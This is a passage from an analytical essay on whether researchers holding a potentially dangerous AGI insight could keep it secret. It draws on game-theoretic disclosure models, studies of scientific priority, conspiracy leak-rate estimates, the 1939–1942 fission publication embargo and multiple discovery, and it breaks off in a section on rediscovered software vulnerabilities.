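As N grows, each discloser does less harm, but a disclosure becomes more likely. Fifty holders with a λ of 2% can expect about a year of silence, so any one of them who publishes today shortens the expected silence by only about a year. If all fifty kept quiet, the idea would stay hidden until somebody new found it, which might take decades. Each holder's small D is a fair measure of the delay lost when that person publishes, but it greatly understates the delay the fifty lose together by not all staying silent.

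There are also practical reasons to be wary of the argument. D is an average, and there is a 37% chance that the silence would have lasted longer. With ten holders, there is about a 17% chance that the other nine would have kept quiet for more than ten years. A holder also has to guess N and λ, and the guess can be far off. Somebody who believes there are fifty holders when there are two will estimate that publishing ends the silence a year early, when on average it ends it fifty years early. People who want to publish also have a motive to believe that others are about to.

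### Why trust sustains silence and suspicion ends it

So far, λ has simply been a number, but holders choose whether to disclose, and their choices depend partly on what they expect of one another. Let c be what a holder gains personally by disclosing, in money, recognition or satisfaction. Here, h is how much the holder minds losing a year of delay, not a month as before, after allowing for the chance that the idea is wrong. Compared with never disclosing, disclosure gains c and costs h for each of D years. The holder therefore discloses if

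c > hD

The ratio c/h is the number of years of delay that a person would give up for the personal gain. Suppose it is two years for each of ten holders. They are not especially greedy, since any of them would refuse to publish if doing so shortened the delay by three years.

If they trust one another, each expects the others to disclose only through carelessness or an occasional change of heart, at a rate of 2%. D is then 5.6 years, far more than the two-year minimum they would accept, so they all keep quiet. The actual rate therefore stays at 2%, which justifies their trust.

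Now suppose that the same ten people expect each other to disclose at a rate of 10%. D falls to 1.1 years. For each of them the gain from publishing now outweighs the loss, so they all hurry to publish, and the real rate climbs well above 10%, which confirms their suspicion. Only their expectations have changed. The idea, its danger and the holders' values are the same as before. In this example, silence lasts only if the expected rate stays below a tipping point of 5.6% each, at which D is two years. A false rumour that somebody is about to publish could be enough to raise the expected rate above that point.

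One eager person can have the same effect. If nine holders have a λ of 2% and the tenth has a λ of 50%, D falls from 5.6 years to 1.5 for each of the nine. That is below two years, so if they know about the tenth person, they will prefer to publish first, which ends the silence before the tenth person does anything.

Silence can also end because the number of holders grows. Even if everyone's rate stays at 2%, D falls to two years once there are 26 holders, so a silence among people like these can't survive in a larger group. Ten holders joined by four more each year would reach that size in four years. The silence may end sooner if holders look ahead. Someone in the second year who expects it to end by the fourth will publish, because doing so gives up less than two years of delay. But then silence ends by the second year, so a holder today also gives up less than two years by publishing,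 and may as well publish now.

This last argument requires everyone to reason several steps ahead and trust that the others will too, which people rarely manage. In the box game that Lewis and colleagues ran, players barely adjusted their behaviour to the size of the group. Holders who paid so little attention to group size would also be slow to notice that a growing group had made their silence pointless, so the silence might last longer.

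Holders also don't know each other's values of c and h, which may change the analysis. *Fear of novelty* (2014) models scholars who adopt a new idea only if they expect enough of their peers to adopt it too. When each scholar has only a noisy private impression of how promising the idea is, the game has one equilibrium, in which scholars adopt an idea if their impression of it passes a threshold. Holders' private doubts could similarly determine which of the two disclosure outcomes occurs. In the model, research advances in large jumps separated by long periods in which new ideas fail to catch on. If AI research is like that, a disclosed insight might go unread for years, and D would overstate the harm of publishing it.

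### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma can look alike from outside. In an assurance game, people are happy to cooperate as long as they are confident that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if they all cooperated.

Whether silence lasts or unravels can depend on c, the reward for disclosing the idea. Suppose two holders each value a year of delay at one point. If both keep quiet, the idea stays hidden for ten years, until an outsider finds it. If only one discloses, the delay is lost and the discloser receives c. If both disclose at the same time, the delay is also lost and they share c.

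| | Assurance game (c = 4) | Prisoner's dilemma (c = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | 10 points each | 10 points each |
| One discloses | 4 for the discloser, 0 for the other | 14 for the discloser, 0 for the other |
| Both disclose | 2 points each | 7 points each |

When c is 4, a holder who trusts the other to keep quiet does best by keeping quiet too, which earns 10 points instead of 4. A holder who expects the other to publish does best by publishing too, which earns 2 points instead of none. When c is 14, publishing is better in both cases, although both holders end up with 7 points when they could have had 10 by keeping quiet. If c were above 20, both holders would earn more if they both published than if they both kept quiet, so only the rest of the world would lose.

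Ten people who each accept two years of lost delay are playing an assurance game. They need good evidence that the others are keeping quiet, but unorganised holders can hardly collect it, since asking around may give the idea away. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence wouldn't help, because the holders would publish anyway, and only a change in c or h could stop them.

Trust is also harder to maintain in larger groups. In the two-person assurance game, keeping quiet is the better choice if the other person is at least 25% likely to do the same. If nine others all have to keep quiet, a holder with the same payoffs needs to be about 86% confident that each one will.

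### Credit for being first

For an academic researcher, much of c is credit, which goes mainly to whoever publishes first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models a race between researchers who make breakthroughs in private and then choose how long to develop their ideas before disclosing them. Waiting longer improves the work but gives a rival more time to publish first. With two equally able researchers, the race has only one equilibrium, whereas the ten holders above have two because they care about delay for its own sake. Researchers who care only about priority will all publish eventually, so they choose only when. In this model, the more efficient of two researchers always waits longer.

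A holder who cares only about credit should wait as long as the idea's value is growing faster than (N − 1)λ times the share of the credit lost by coming second. With ten holders and a λ of 2%, the yearly rate of somebody else publishing first is 18%. If coming second means losing all the credit, the idea has to gain 18% in value each year to be worth holding back. If it means losing a fifth of the credit, a gain of about 4% is enough.

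Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this share in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers must upload their results to a public database before publishing a paper, and the database hides the details until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein could therefore identify 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had finished the same structure before any of them could see a rival's data. Papers from the teams that came second received 21% fewer citations than those from the teams that came first, so a losing paper got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

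Scientists believe the penalty is much worse. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the winner's. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the measured rate was 3%. Multiplying the two suggests they expected to lose about 16% of their citations to this risk, compared with a measured loss of less than 1%. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), his business school's magazine, that scientists imagine the consequences are catastrophic when they probably aren't. When silence depends on what people expect, their exaggerated estimates are the relevant figures.

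However, the measured penalty for being scooped is probably lower than what the holder of a hazardous insight would face. The scooped teams in the main sample had already finished their work, so most could still publish it. Papers scooped before they reached a top journal were rarely if ever accepted there. Someone who has kept an idea in their head for three years, with no experiments and no draft, can claim very little credit once a rival publishes it.

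Credit also depends on who claims it. When a well-known laboratory beat a relatively unknown one, it received 65% of the two teams' citations, but when the unknown laboratory won, it received only 46%. An unknown holder therefore has less to gain from publishing first than a famous one, which slightly favours silence among people who post anonymously on forums. They may still think they have more to gain if a famous discovery looks like their only way to become known.

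*Race to the Bottom*, a companion study by Hill and Stein, used what researchers would have known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Projects ranked near the top were 60% more likely to end up in a race than those near the bottom. Researchers also finished the top-ranked projects more than two months sooner and did noticeably poorer work on them. An important idea draws more people, and each has more reason to hurry. If AI researchers behave in the same way, an insight that promised AGI would have an unusually large N and c.

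But incentives can weaken the effect. Some structural biologists work in publicly funded groups that map a wide variety of proteins, and they care less about publishing first. The link between a project's promise and poor work was weaker among them. Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with researchers from several fields, and those told to imagine strong competition said they would work faster and make fewer checks. This lends some support to Byrnes's request that managers stop tying salaries and promotions to open publication, although scientists who work more slowly and carefully still publish eventually.

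Others' silence can also make a researcher less sure of an idea. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, studies two rivals who each receive private evidence about a risky project and compete to invest in it first. Whoever moves first knows that the other has held back, perhaps after seeing something discouraging, so both wait for more evidence than they would if they could see each other's results. The holder of an AGI insight might similarly reason that if the idea is as natural as it seems, other people may have tried it and found that it doesn't work. This would lower both the expected gain and the expected harm of publishing, so it isn't clear whether the holder would become more or less likely to publish.

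### Pay and commercial secrecy

A scientist has to publish an idea to get credit for it, but can be paid for it by telling only one employer. That still counts as disclosure under the definition used here, since the employer would use the insight. It does less to speed up other groups at first, but it makes everyone on the project a holder with their own λ. Companies racing to build AGI could easily offer a researcher more money than citations are worth to them. A holder who wants the money may face something closer to the prisoner's dilemma than to the assurance game.

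A company with an idea has commercial reasons to hide it. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) considers a race in which firms must complete two stages to win and can choose whether to reveal that they have completed the first. It predicts that a firm will reveal this early success only if it comes soon after the race begins, and that after a certain point no firm will disclose anything until the race is over. By contrast, academic researchers in a priority race keep quiet at first and publish when the idea is mature.

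A firm might fear that publishing an idea will help a competitor build it first, as happened with the laser. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory before anyone had built a laser. They received credit for it, but many American laboratories joined the race to make one. Theodore Maiman, who worked at one of those laboratories, built the first working laser in May 1960.

A hazardous insight that only companies hold may therefore stay secret longer than one that academics hold, for reasons unrelated to safety. But this secrecy is a poor substitute for the silence Byrnes wants, because a company that hides a missing piece of AGI from its rivals is presumably using it to build AGI.

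### Holders who want AGI sooner

The condition c > hD assumes that a holder wants AGI delayed. For someone who thinks AGI would cure diseases and end poverty, h is negative, because every year of delay is a loss. Such a person will disclose even if c is zero. Trusting others to stay silent also makes them more likely to disclose, not less, because the longer they expect the silence to last, the more years they can save by ending it.

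A few such people can change the outcome. If 5% of those who might have the insight want AGI sooner, a random group of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them. That chance falls to 35% if the share is 10%, and to 11% if it is 20%. If Byrnes is right that many AI researchers hold this view, a group of ten drawn from the whole field will probably include someone who does, though a group drawn from readers of his blog might not.

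A group that has kept quiet for some time contains fewer people eager to publish, because they would probably have done so by now. Suppose that one in ten potential holders has a λ of 50% a year and the rest have a λ of 2%. The average for a newcomer is 6.8%. Among people who have had the idea for three years without disclosing it, only about one in 40 is eager to publish, and the average is 3.2%. New holders therefore disclose at about twice the rate of these older ones. This makes rediscovery a greater threat to silence than the earlier calculation suggested, since that calculation gave newcomers the same λ as everyone else.

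### What leaked conspiracies say about λ

The 2% figure is invented, so it would help to have a measured rate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated one for people who take part in a conspiracy. He wanted to know whether claims such as a faked moon landing could be true, given how many people would have had to keep the secret. His formula for the probability L that a conspiracy of N people has leaked after t years is

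L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where p is the chance per year that a given member leaks. For small groups this is practically the same as the model above, with p in place of λ. For large ones it differs, because the expected number of leaks can never exceed one a year.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out. One was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme that the US National Security Agency had run for about six years when Edward Snowden exposed it. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin was available. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI, which came out about six years after a scientist there began to complain. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of leaking by the time it did. His estimates of p ranged from about four in a million per year for PRISM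 and Tuskegee to 245 in a million for the FBI.

For the rest of the paper he used the lowest figure, to be generous to conspiracy theorists. Even so, a group that wants a 95% chance of keeping its secret for five years can have no more than about 2,500 members. The limit is 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965 had known that the moon landings were faked, the secret would almost certainly have come out within four years.

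The original formula was wrong for groups whose size changes. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced it with one that adds up the risk over time, as the calculation with four new holders a year does. His results for groups of constant size were unaffected.

At these rates, ten researchers would keep a secret for an implausibly long time, averaging about 400 years at the highest rate and 24,000 at the lowest. A λ of 2% is about 80 times the highest rate and nearly 5,000 times the lowest.

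Part of the problem is how Grimes estimated the leak rate. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as conspirators, though he acknowledged that far fewer would have known about PRISM. If the group was much smaller, each member's leak rate must have been higher. His choice of cases biases the rate in the other direction, by an amount that is harder to measure. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that a sample of exposed secrets can't be used to work out how many others have never come out. He adds that the people who exposed these three were not conspirators. Snowden, for instance, learned about the surveillance through his work and objected to it. So the figures don't really measure how often conspirators betray each other.

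Grimes assumes that members are dedicated to concealment, which independent researchers are not. This is a larger problem than the quality of the estimates, and better ones wouldn't solve it. Employees of a secret agency have signed agreements, know who else is involved and can go to prison for talking. Hagen notes that Snowden took enormous risks. An LLM sceptic with an idea has not promised anyone to keep it secret and may not know that other holders exist. They are more likely to be rewarded for publishing, perhaps with a job offer, than punished. Grimes himself says that his model leaves out people's motives, which account for most of λ among holders.

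Someone who reveals a conspiracy has to be believed, and Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions that changed nothing because nobody could tell whether they were true. Someone who leaks a working algorithm doesn't need to be trusted, because any programmer with a copy can run it to check that it works. Outsiders may well also rediscover an algorithm by thinking hard about intelligence, whereas they can't work out the details of a government plot that way.

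Hagen observes that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, so eventual exposure doesn't mean that they failed. Similarly, if holders who want to delay AGI stay silent for five years before the idea gets out, they have still gained up to five years, provided somebody used the time well.

We can infer little about λ from the sceptics' experience so far. If five people have each withheld the same idea for three years, that makes fifteen person-years of silence without a disclosure. This would happen 22% of the time if λ were 10%, and 5% of the time if it were 20%. At 20%, ten holders would stay silent for an average of six months. The people who announce that they are withholding an idea are also the ones most likely to stay silent, because anyone who had the same idea and published it would not be counted among them.

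## The physicists who tried to keep fission results secret, 1939–1942

The closest historical test of such a silence took place in nuclear physics. In early 1939, a few physicists, several of them refugees from Nazi Europe, tried to persuade colleagues in four countries to stop publishing results that might lead to an atomic bomb. They failed within about three months, but succeeded when they tried again in 1940.

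In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of fission, in which a uranium nucleus hit by a neutron, an uncharged particle, can split in two and release a great deal of energy. If the splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, these can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in a chain reaction. In January 1939 nobody knew how many neutrons each fission released. If the average was well above one, uranium might be used to generate power for a city or to make a bomb that could destroy one.

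### Two laboratories

Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the story from interviews and the physicists' letters. The neutron measurement was difficult because experimenters had to fire many neutrons at uranium and then detect the few extra ones that fission produced. It took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions. Only two groups were attempting it. One was in Paris, where Frédéric Joliot worked with Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski. The other was at Columbia University in New York, around Enrico Fermi, who had recently fled Fascist Italy, and Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian refugee with no job. Both Fermi and the French group believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem, so they underestimated how much their own silence could achieve.

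Szilárd had thought about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nuclear process that could sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unreceptive because they thought his chain reaction would not work, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and considered secrecy contrary to the practice of science.

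Szilárd's colleagues had some reason to doubt him. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy who later wrote *Restricted Data*, called Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary" and pointed out that no experiment supported his early speculations. Szilárd was looking for the wrong kind of reaction and planned to start with the wrong elements. His warning turned out to be right, but in 1935 his colleagues had no good way to tell it from a crank's.

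### What Szilárd asked for

When Szilárd raised the subject of secrecy in January 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilárd remembered that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he considered unlikely, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking every precaution.

On February 2, Szilárd wrote to Joliot that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, particularly in the hands of certain governments, and that physicists should perhaps keep the subject out of print. He made no definite request. The letter was meant only to explain a cable he would send if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French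 concluded that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published the finding that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia group had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilárd and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. His decision followed something close to the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues proposed 74 years later.

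When news of the French paper arrived, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilárd replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He also argued that Joliot would eventually have to cooperate, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. Fermi and Szilárd left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia.

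While Pegram deliberated, Szilárd's friends approached other laboratories. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, telegraphed his old friend Halban with a more developed plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so they would not lose credit for being first, but the journals would not print them until it was clear that publication would do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime, so anyone who refused to join would lose early access to everyone else's work.

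Two prominent British physicists, P.M.S. Blackett and John Cockcroft, quickly promised their support. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could hide important results from military experts. He went along with the plan anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results, though he apparently didn't send it straight away. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had observed uranium emitting a different kind of neutron, promised to withhold future papers. The organisers also recruited John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. The main thing they still needed was the agreement of the French.

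### Why the French published

Around April 5, Joliot's group cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Carnegie work. Szilárd answered that the Carnegie result was harmless, since it concerned neutrons that came out some seconds after fission and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. He asked again whether the French would delay publication. Joliot replied, "question studied my opinion is to publish now".

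On April 7 the French sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, and *Nature* published it on April 22. The true figure is about 2.5. Pegram, who didn't know how many people Szilárd's friends had won over, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group released its papers too.

In their telegrams, the French gave only one reason, that the news was already out. Weart reports several others, but members of the group recalled these later, in some cases decades later, and they may be tidier than the group's thinking was at the time.

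The French were concerned partly about priority. They feared that if they held back, rivals who published would eclipse them, and they would struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power. They had probably also seen an American news release that wrongly described their March discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result.

The French physicists also doubted the danger. Like Fermi and Bohr, they thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Physicists at the time imagined a bomb containing tons of natural uranium, and the French were right that nobody would build one of those. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating out a large amount of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. These two materials make a bomb practical.

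Finally, they expected other people to publish. Such a pact had no precedent, and as far as they knew its only backers were two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. They also thought that manuscripts circulating in four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Joliot believed strongly in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy in any case.

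In the condition *c* > *hD*, concern for priority raises *c*, doubt about the danger lowers *h*, and distrust lowers *D*, so all three pushed the French towards publishing. It is hard to say which mattered most, but doubt about the danger can't have been enough by itself, since Fermi and Bohr shared it and still agreed to keep quiet. One difference is that Szilárd and his friends argued with Fermi and Bohr in person, while Joliot received a vague letter and, after a long silence, a few telegrams. A comparison of three men proves little, but it fits the earlier argument that silence depends on trust.

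The French estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. The news may also have helped to start Soviet research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study of Szilárd, states that Joliot's publication caused several world powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. Weart makes the narrower claim that the paper set off official research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. German physicists already knew about fission and could eventually have counted the neutrons themselves, so the paper probably sped up their work by months or years.

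### The silence of 1940

Joliot's paper revealed the neutron count, but that was only one of the secrets of the atomic bomb. Between June 1939 and the spring of 1940, physicists found that a reactor could work with the right material to slow the neutrons, that carbon was such a material, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that enough uranium-235 for a bomb could be separated from natural uranium. They published none of these four discoveries at the time. If AGI also depends on several separate insights, withholding the rest could still be useful after one becomes public.

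After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was still neutral, kept publishing. Szilárd and Albert Einstein had helped bring about a government committee on uranium, and Szilárd hoped it would deal with secrecy. He told its chairman that physicists who had not yet made their names should be compensated for not publishing, and suggested extra pay from a special fund. The committee rarely met and did almost nothing. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists might censor themselves.

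Szilárd had already begun to do this, one paper at a time. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked it not to print them until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd suggested keeping that number secret too. But this time Pegram sided with Szilárd, and Fermi complied.

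In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper arguing that neutrons would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilárd replied that his own paper was secret and implied that there was an official effort to withhold papers, which was at best an exaggeration. Turner asked the journal to delay publishing his paper.

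On June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed an important letter despite the effort at secrecy. In it, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported making neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. They had not seen its connection to fission. Greater caution can't prevent this kind of disclosure, because the people publishing don't recognise the hazard. The model of the unilateralist's curse leaves out such cases because it assumes that everyone with the insight at least asks whether releasing it would do harm.

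Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and their protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilárd and Wigner. Breit, who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, argued for censorship at a meeting of its research council. The council set up a committee on publications and put him in charge of the part dealing with uranium. On his own initiative, he wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would circulate the papers by mail, release the harmless ones and show the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. He expected the sensitive papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

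The editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were pursuing the defeated French army as he wrote. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission. It did this without any help from the government, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

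The promise of later credit was kept in practice. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at the University of California submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* after they discovered plutonium in December 1940. The details remained unpublished until after the war.

But the physicists soon lost control of the arrangement. Wellerstein told Grace that control passed from individuals to journals, then to civilian officials, and by 1943 to the military. The people who set up the arrangement had expected it to be temporary. A review in Science for the People quotes *Restricted Data* as saying that the first to promote nuclear secrecy were "scientists who considered secrecy anathema to their interests".

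### Did a withheld number mislead Germany?

The most famous success that historians credit to this silence concerns a measurement of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, works well but was extremely scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, is much easier to obtain. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water and never got enough. Weart writes that if Fermi and Anderson had published their much lower figure for carbon's absorption, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

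Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute most of this story. Physicists in both countries worked out absorption from *L*, a measure of how far neutrons spread through a block of graphite, using

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where σₐ measures how readily the graphite absorbs neutrons, σₛ how readily carbon scatters them, and *N* is here the density of atoms. Both sides took σₛ to be about 4 barns (the barn is a unit of area that nuclear physicists use for such probabilities), but the modern value is 4.93. This error made every sample seem to absorb roughly a fifth more than it did. Park and colleagues corrected the figures:

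| Graphite | Wartime absorption (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, an early American grade | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, American, from purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, made for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Pure carbon has a neutron absorption cross-section of about 3.2 millibarns. Most of the remaining absorption in graphite comes from impurities, above all boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi's group considered. Bothe wrongly blamed the carbon itself, but he was right that German graphite was impractical.

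His colleagues soon found the boron. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, reported it in April 1941, and the German army acknowledged it in a February 1942 review but called purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and its steel industry was desperately short of coke of any kind. The Americans were luckier. A graphite company in Pennsylvania had found that coke from a nearby oil firm was unusually pure, and physicists who visited the company in the winter of 1941–42 suggested further improvements. Before that, Szilárd and Fermi had also seriously considered giving up on graphite.

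Germany would also have learned less from the withheld number than it appears. Fermi and Anderson got 3.0 millibarns in April 1940, close to the true value, but Park and colleagues think that errors in the experiment produced this result. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German programme, had already predicted 3.0. A published American figure might have made Bothe suspect his sample sooner, but it would not have given Germany cleaner coke. After the war, Heisenberg encouraged the story that Bothe's mistake was to blame. The historian Mark Walker has challenged people who took Heisenberg's claims at face value.

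German secrecy may have harmed the German effort as much as American secrecy did. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's boron result. MIRI cautiously concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. The case for the silence is somewhat stronger if other countries count. Soviet physicists also failed to take carbon seriously at first, and Weart thinks Fermi and Anderson's result could have changed their minds.

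### What the missing papers gave away

In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak, two young physicists in Leningrad, discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by anything. Flyorov later noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start its own, according to a review of David Holloway's research in The New York Review of Books. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes Igor Golovin, a Soviet colleague, as recalling that the complete American silence about the 1940 discovery also helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under development.

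Historians disagree about what the letter achieved. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) credits it with prompting Stalin to set up a bomb programme. But *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the first Soviet intelligence reports on foreign bomb work to the autumn of 1941, months before Flyorov wrote. The government ordered uranium research to resume on September 28, 1942, about five months after his letter. Spies were probably at least as important as the missing papers.

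Flyorov could infer so much because physicists in a busy field had suddenly stopped publishing. Someone with an unpublished idea who wonders whether others have it too can learn much less from silence, because no papers on it have ever appeared. LLM sceptics who have published nothing about their ideas leave no noticeable gap, though a well-known research group would if it abruptly stopped publishing on one subject.

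### What made the difference, and whether AI has it

Szilárd's aims hardly changed between 1939 and 1940, and his plan had already included delayed printing and protected priority. The largest change was the war. Lawrence said he changed his mind because of events in Europe rather than anything new in physics, and the fall of France made it much easier to accept a sacrifice that had seemed absurd a year earlier. AI researchers have had no comparable shock, and they still disagree about whether earlier AGI would be a disaster.

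Breit also needed to persuade only a few editors, because nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's hands. An AI researcher can post a paper on arXiv, code on GitHub, or an explanation on a forum without asking an editor. Fission research also required rare equipment and large amounts of uranium and graphite, which limited how many people could repeat a result. If Byrnes is right that AGI needs only a gaming chip, far more people could rediscover and test the missing idea.

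Deferred credit would be easier to arrange. The commenter who stored dated predictions somewhere safe already has part of what Breit offered, but lacks a respected body that would read the work in confidence and later vouch for its date and for the sacrifice of not publishing it. Unlike physics in 1939, AI also has a few wealthy companies that keep results secret for commercial reasons and can pay researchers for unpublished ideas.

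The most important difference is that American and British physicists could hide their results from Germany, their common enemy, while sharing them with one another and with their own governments. An LLM sceptic who wants to delay AGI has to hide the idea from every group that might build it, including those at home. Breit's committee was not trying to delay research at home, which continued behind the censorship, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945.

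## How an idea gets out when nobody announces it

An idea can spread even if no holder announces it. Someone else may think of it independently, work it out from hints, or learn it from a colleague who has changed employers. Each of these adds a holder, and a growing group stays silent for much less time than one of fixed size.

### Having the same idea

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery" (1961) that most discoveries have several independent discoverers, at least potentially. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 cases of multiple discovery, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought that once the groundwork for a discovery exists and enough people care about the problem, somebody will almost certainly make it. Many discoveries seem to have one discoverer only because everyone else who was close gave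 up when they saw the result in print.

Some of the best evidence comes from scientists who didn't publish their discoveries. Henry Cavendish found in the early 1770s that electrical force weakens with the square of distance, and in 1781 he found what we now call Ohm's law, but he published neither. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the first in 1785 and Georg Ohm published the second in 1827, decades before James Clerk Maxwell edited Cavendish's notes. Carl Friedrich Gauss kept his work on non-Euclidean geometry to himself because he feared an outcry. Nikolai Lobachevsky published the same idea in 1829, and János Bolyai did so in 1832. Both of Cavendish's results went unpublished for more than a decade, but far fewer people did science then.

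We can't use Merton's list to estimate how often multiple discovery happens, because it leaves out ideas that only one person had. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, offered a simple model of chance in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples. About 37% of the apples are chosen by no one, 37% by one man, and 26% by two or more. A man is more likely to be sharing his apple than these figures suggest, because more men hold the popular apples. The chance that none of the other 999 men chose his apple is 0.999^999, or about 37%, so he has a 63% chance of sharing it. With 500 men, that chance would be 39%, and with 3,000 it would be 95%.

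On this model, as more people join the field, someone with an AGI insight should expect more of them to have the same insight. But the apples in the model are all equally easy to reach, while some ideas are very hard to find even though they are simple once somebody has them. *Foom & Doom 1* gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers. Nobody has proved it, despite a million-dollar prize, but the proof could still turn out to be short.

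### Software flaws that people find twice

Computer security is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured rediscovery. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program. Somebody who finds one can report it to the program's maker, sell it or keep it. Governments keep some for spying, and the risk of doing so depends partly on how soon somebody else finds the same flaw.

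In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of which the makers rated high or critical in severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties reported it before the maker published a fix.

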